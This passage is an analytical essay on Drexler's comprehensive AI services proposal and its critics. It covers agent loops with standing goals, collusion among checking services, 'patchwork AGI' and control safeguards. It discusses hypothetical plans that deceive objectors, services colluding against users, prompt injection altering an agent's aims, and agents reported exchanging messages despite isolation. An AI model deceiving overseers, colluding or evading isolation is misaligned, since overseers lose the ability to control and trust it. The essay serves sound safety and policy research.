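Other measures could prompt a new assessment after release. Signatories have to run lighter evaluations at points they define themselves, for instance based on user access or the model's "affordances", which can include the tools it can use. They also have to reassess their safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to believe it has become materially inadequate. The Code gives the example of a safeguard that has become much less effective. A new model from another company could weaken a safeguard this way, although the Code does not mention this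 case.

The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. A company that just connects other providers' endpoints therefore has no duties under it, even though that company may know the most about the combination.

Developers' own frameworks also focused at first on single models. Jones and colleagues noted in 2024 that the public policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic described how to assess the misuse potential of individual models. In Europe, a revision of the Code could add a duty to test likely combinations. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

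## What the comprehensive AI services proposal claims, and what survives

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected comprehensive AI services (CAIS) to amount together to general intelligence, although each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. He based his case for safety on what each service aims at, how people direct the collection, and how hard it would be for services to conspire. Readers can easily mistake the bounds on each service for a limit on what the services can do together, which would make a duty to test likely combinations unnecessary.

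Drexler wrote the report between 2016 and 2018 at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the work on AI safety at the time was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people can. Researchers usually pictured AGI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world. Drexler thought they were modelling it too closely on human minds. He starts from a behaviour that somebody wants and asks how to produce it, rather than asking how a complex system will behave.

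### How narrow services add up to a general one

In Drexler's account, a complex service combines more specialised ones, some of which coordinate the others. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, needs components for vision, planning, speech recognition and language understanding. Large companies already work this way. A chemical manufacturer needs experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but would gain little by merging their daily work into one job. Whoever coordinates them needs only part of what each of them knows.

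Specialisation can also appear without anyone planning it. Drexler cites a Google translation system in which a managing component passes each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks all had the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

A large collection needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as vectors, lists of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Take just two dimensions, one for summarising and one for translating. A request to summarise a Portuguese study might be (0.8, 0.6), and its similarity to three available services would be:

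summariser (1, 0): 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80

translator (0, 1): 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60

summariser of foreign texts (0.6, 0.8): 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

The coordinating program would send the request to the summariser of foreign texts. Real systems use tens to thousands of dimensions. The Chinese company Alibaba was already recommending products this way, across billions of items and customers.

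Each service covers some range of tasks, and a request may fall into a gap that no service covers. Drexler proposes filling these gaps with services that develop new services. One of these might train a new model on demand, which would make the first request slow and expensive. If that fails, broader systems that carry out AI research could search for a new design.

He therefore writes in section 39.10 that the size of the tiles does not determine how much they cover together, and in section 39.11 that integrated, extensible services constitute general artificial intelligence. Elsewhere he equates the "C" in CAIS with the "G" in AGI. He adds that combined services could reproduce the behaviour of a single AGI agent, and could also build an AGI agent whose goals conflict with human ones.

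### Three meanings of "bounded"

A service can be limited in its abilities, its goals, or what it may use and affect. Drexler treats these limits differently for a single service than for the whole collection of services.

| Meaning of "bounded" | One service | The whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow in capability | Often, but not necessarily | No, the collection is general |
| Limited in goals and agency | Yes, it completes a task and stops | Only if people design and direct it that way |
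| Limited in time, resources and effects | Yes, if its developers set and enforce such limits | Only if people design and direct it that way |

Drexler's standard example of a broad service is translation. Knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology improves a translation, so an excellent translation system might know more than any person. But its task is only to turn one text into another and then stop, and money, influence or a longer existence would not help it do so. In his view, a system of any level of intelligence can have a small goal.

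Drexler offers ways to control the collection of services, but no guarantee. He sees no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it. The risks he lists include connected services that unintentionally start to behave like an agent, and people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

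### Abilities that are missing and abilities that are blocked

The evidence on recombination supports Drexler's claim that narrow parts can make a broader whole. Capabilities can be combined to do things that none of them can do alone. For example, a small model completed a puzzle of more than a million moves when an external program tracked the position.

An ordinary set of endpoints is much less than CAIS, which includes services that develop new services. A closure calculation starts from a fixed list of capabilities and rules. A service that develops new services would extend both, but the user in the beaver example doesn't have one. Finding the right service for a task is also harder than the tiling picture suggests, since even the best routing methods often fail to choose the model that would have answered correctly.

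Drexler was less successful at predicting what kind of system would provide each service. He argued that strong optimisation for a task removes other abilities, because they use computing power without improving the result. Just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers, he reasoned, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle.

A single large language model can translate, summarise and write code, and developers can easily adapt it to any of these jobs. When Drexler looked back at his report in 2023, he wrote that he had instead imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He had come to think that general ability makes it easier to specialise.

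If a translation system lacks the ability to plan routes, no series of requests will get a route out of it. But GPT-6 Astra's standard tier only blocks an ability that the underlying model still has. Drexler's argument from optimisation therefore gives little reassurance about endpoints that restrict a general model with rules.

### A calling program with a standing goal

Even if every service finishes its task and stops, a calling program can start it again. The beaver script has a memory and repeats small tasks hundreds of times, but it is barely an agent, because its author fixed every step and it ends when the report is done. Two changes would make it one. The script would have to ask a planning model what to do next, and it would have to keep running until somebody stopped it. If g is the goal and sₙ is the record of everything up to step n, each cycle looks like this:

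aₙ = planner(g, sₙ)

oₙ = the result of carrying out aₙ

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ together with aₙ and oₙ

Suppose g is "keep the report on beavers up to date". Each call to the planner takes seconds and leaves the model unchanged, but the program could keep finding new studies and revising the text for years. The combination pursues a long-term goal even though none of its services does. Drexler recommends using copies of a model that keep no memory from one problem to the next, but here the record sₙ restores that memory outside the model. Many of today's AI agents are loops of this kind, so we learn little about an agent from knowing that each call inside it is bounded.

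The calling program stores the goal and sends it to the planner with each call, and the planner doesn't keep it between calls. Whoever controls the program can change the goal by editing one line, which is much easier than changing a goal trained into a model. A provider that sells only the planner may see the goal in the requests but can't edit it.

Other aims can enter through the record, either from a prompt injection or from the planner writing down intermediate aims no person chose. Safety researchers discussed the second possibility soon after Drexler's report appeared. A reading list by Pablo (2022) includes responses from Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo dated January 2019.

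Shah gave an example with two bounded services. A plan maker spends an hour making a plan for any long-term task, and a plan executor carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Shah suggested that the pair would be generally intelligent but would not develop the subgoals that people fear in a powerful agent, such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

Wei Dai asked what would prevent the plan maker from answering a request to cure cancer with a plan that would wipe out humanity and deceive anyone who might object. Shah conceded that he had been wrong. He replied that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of in the service, and he thought this would make them easier to deal with. A person, or a model trained to predict what people approve of, can examine a plan before anything executes it.

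This advantage lasts only while somebody checks the plans. Dai expected a builder in a hurry to remove the check and have the plan maker write plans directly for the machine that executes them.

CAIS allows for such loops, because Drexler counts agents as one kind of service. He recommends stable agents with limited tasks, but the services don't enforce this. Whoever builds the loop can set g to "make as much money as possible" and call the same endpoints.

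### Whether people would keep directing the services

Drexler expects people to go on choosing the goals. Competition may favour leaving decisions to AI when they must be made fast. But he argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic planning, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He also expects senior decision makers to want to keep their authority.

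In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) thought Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. He predicted strong pressure to take people out of the loop for efficiency. Shah replied that a person can stay in charge while AI does most of the work, much as a driver follows a navigation app but checks that it isn't leading onto a closed road. Ngo answered that the AI would then be like a chief executive and the person like a board of directors, which can dismiss the executive but doesn't make most of the decisions.

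The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued that AI tools tend to turn into agents. An agent saves its owner time and money because no person has to approve each step. It can also learn better than a passive tool because it can choose which data to gather and which calculations to run.

Drexler responds to arguments like this by saying that the useful mechanisms need not be inside one agent. A thousand self-driving cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car. A central system can learn from all of it and send out updates without any car learning by itself. He argues that a single agent seems simpler because its complexity is hidden inside it, and that it would still need equivalents of all those services and a way to coordinate them.

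Ngo also objected that a service that combines others to perform new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world, and that if it also has goals, it can pursue them through the services it directs. He expected Drexler to reply that this coordinating service could itself be made of bounded services, and Shah said he would argue the same. Ngo and Shah agreed that much depends on whether anyone can split coordination this way and still compete with a unified system.

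Later experiments partly support Ngo, because the plan usually came from people or from a larger model than those that did the rest of the work. But there is no sign in these experiments that the planner had any goal beyond the question it was working on.

### Limits on time, resources and effects

Drexler would give each task a limited scope and duration, because a system that has to answer within a minute gains nothing from a plan that pays off in a year. He would also have developers penalise resource use and side effects during training. Ngo asked whether a service would seize extra resources if they helped it within its limits. Shah agreed that it would, but hoped that the time allowed would be too short to seize and use large resources. This becomes less likely as AI systems get faster, since they can do more in the same time. Limits on individual tasks also do not constrain a program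 that keeps calling the service with new ones.

Drexler also relies on controlling information. He writes that a component cannot pass on information it does not have, so controls at its boundary also affect every system it works with. This is true of a single component, but several can combine their information to derive a fact that none of them was given, as with the two department totals that reveal the head's salary. To keep a fact from a collection of services, a provider has to ensure that they cannot derive it together, just as a limit on effects must cover everything the parts can do jointly.

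Drexler also does not claim that the effects of the whole collection of services would stay small. AI theorists expect powerful agents with almost any goal to protect themselves, keep their goals intact, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Drexler thinks a world full of AI services would tend to produce the same results, even if no service planned them. For instance, software that works well stays in use, and a service that people pay for can obtain more computing power. He compares this to an economy, which has such tendencies without having a will. The comparison is only partly comforting, since economies also cause harm that nobody intended.

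An overseer can watch which services a program uses, which is one practical advantage over a single opaque agent. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one for making poisons might trigger a warning. The overseer has to see all the calls, though, and no single provider can when a customer uses several companies or a downloaded model.

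### Collusion between services

Drexler would use some AI systems to check others, which works only if they do not collude against the user. He considers highly capable question-answering systems that may each have a reason to deceive. He argues that collusion is harder when there are many different systems and each one answers only once, remembers nothing and knows little about the others' actions or circumstances. He would have several systems propose answers and several others criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception.

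Adding critics exposes more deceptive answers only if the critics differ. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten critics exposes a deceptive answer 30% of the time. If they do so independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they run on the same model and always react alike, it is 70%, the same as with one critic. Adding independent critics also blocks more honest answers. If each wrongly objects to 5% of honest answers, and one objection is enough to block an answer, ten independent critics will block about 40% of them.

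The argument shows how an operator could prevent collusion, but operators may not create the conditions it requires. Endpoints often share an underlying model, and the OpenAI agents that METR investigated exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated.

Whether the services would collude hardly matters for recombination, because a calling program can carry results from one to the next without any of them having information about the others. Critics can protect a user from deceptive services, but a user who wants a forbidden combination can leave the critics out.

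### General intelligence that nobody designed

Drexler describes services that developers build and connect on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider what might happen when many companies' agents start to work together without a common design. They cite Drexler as a precedent and argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general. They call this "patchwork AGI".

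Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse trends by running code, and then writes up the results. They say the group has a capability that none of its members has. The example is much like the sourced report on beavers and needs the same test. If the coordinating agent runs on a strong general model, the example does not rule out that this model could do the whole job with the same tools.

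They also give an economic reason to expect such networks. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will use cheaper specialised ones and need systems to divide work among them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier to connect agents. General capability could then build up gradually as the network gains skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating program.

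No company would have set out to build the resulting system, so people might not recognise it at first. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that, if the hypothesis is right, every agent could pass its own alignment audit while the group had general capabilities that no audit had measured. Spera's point that the union of safe sets can be unsafe would then apply to general intelligence.

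To detect patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of information. A fair version of the first test would have to give each member as many calls as the whole group makes.

Some members of the network may be people, whom the network might hire for narrow expert tasks or physical work while setting the objectives itself. Tomašev and colleagues count this as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. It reverses Drexler's arrangement, in which people set the objectives and services do the narrow work.

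There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis so far, and Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals concern a future network, not the present one. Existing groups of agents often do no better than one model with the same budget. When each member holds only some of the facts, the group does much worse than a single agent that has all of them.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to coordinate better than human ones, partly because the agents may be copies of a single model. But copies may lack the variety the hypothesis depends on. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which extends the idea to superintelligence, attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and specialisation. Identical copies can work in parallel, but they won't specialise unless different tools and instructions make them behave differently.

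Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of safeguards, beginning with agent markets kept separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check their outputs before those outputs affected the real world. These safeguards limit what agents can affect, so they could work even if nobody knew in advance what the agents could do together. They would not cover agents operating outside the protected market.

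### General agents as the leading products

Since 2025 the leading AI products have increasingly been general agents, so the services picture may no longer describe what companies build. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is a general model that can do security research without step-by-step direction. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues argued that no single model was close to general, partly because models could complete only short tasks. Most managed software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. METR's "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the limit of what METR's tests can measure reliably.

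Drexler originally expected AGI agents to require conceptual breakthroughs and to offer little that services could not. Dai questioned this in 2019, asking why someone could not simply connect a plan maker, a plan executor and the internet. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted AI development quite well, but that language models suggested general agents were easier to develop than he had thought, and he considered it likely that people would build them. He thought language models also weakened, but did not defeat, his argument that a single general system would be too complex. He also warned that because these models can imitate many kinds of people, they could readily act out the worst behaviour that anyone fears from an agent.

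Parts of the comprehensive AI services proposal still match current practice. As Drexler described, companies mostly train a model first and then sell access to it. They also offer one model as many products with different rules, and general agents call tools, skills and other agents.

A defender of CAIS could add that Drexler never specified what lies behind a service, since he deliberately separated what a system does from how it works. That makes the model hard to refute but also less informative. If one general agent fits the description as well as a thousand narrow services do, it does little to help predict whether companies will build the agent or the services.

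Drexler also meant CAIS as advice, which can still be right even if companies ignore it. Developers can still give each component a task that ends, store the goal where people can read it, and require approval before an agent does anything with serious consequences. Dai doubted that this would make a world of services safe. He argued that many services that reduce risk need broad judgement, while many that increase it need only narrow technical skill and are therefore likely to arrive first.

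Following the advice can also reduce how much agents get done. CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data is similar to what Drexler recommends, and it made groups of agents complete noticeably fewer tasks. A company that competes on how much work its agents can finish has a strong reason to leave such protection out.
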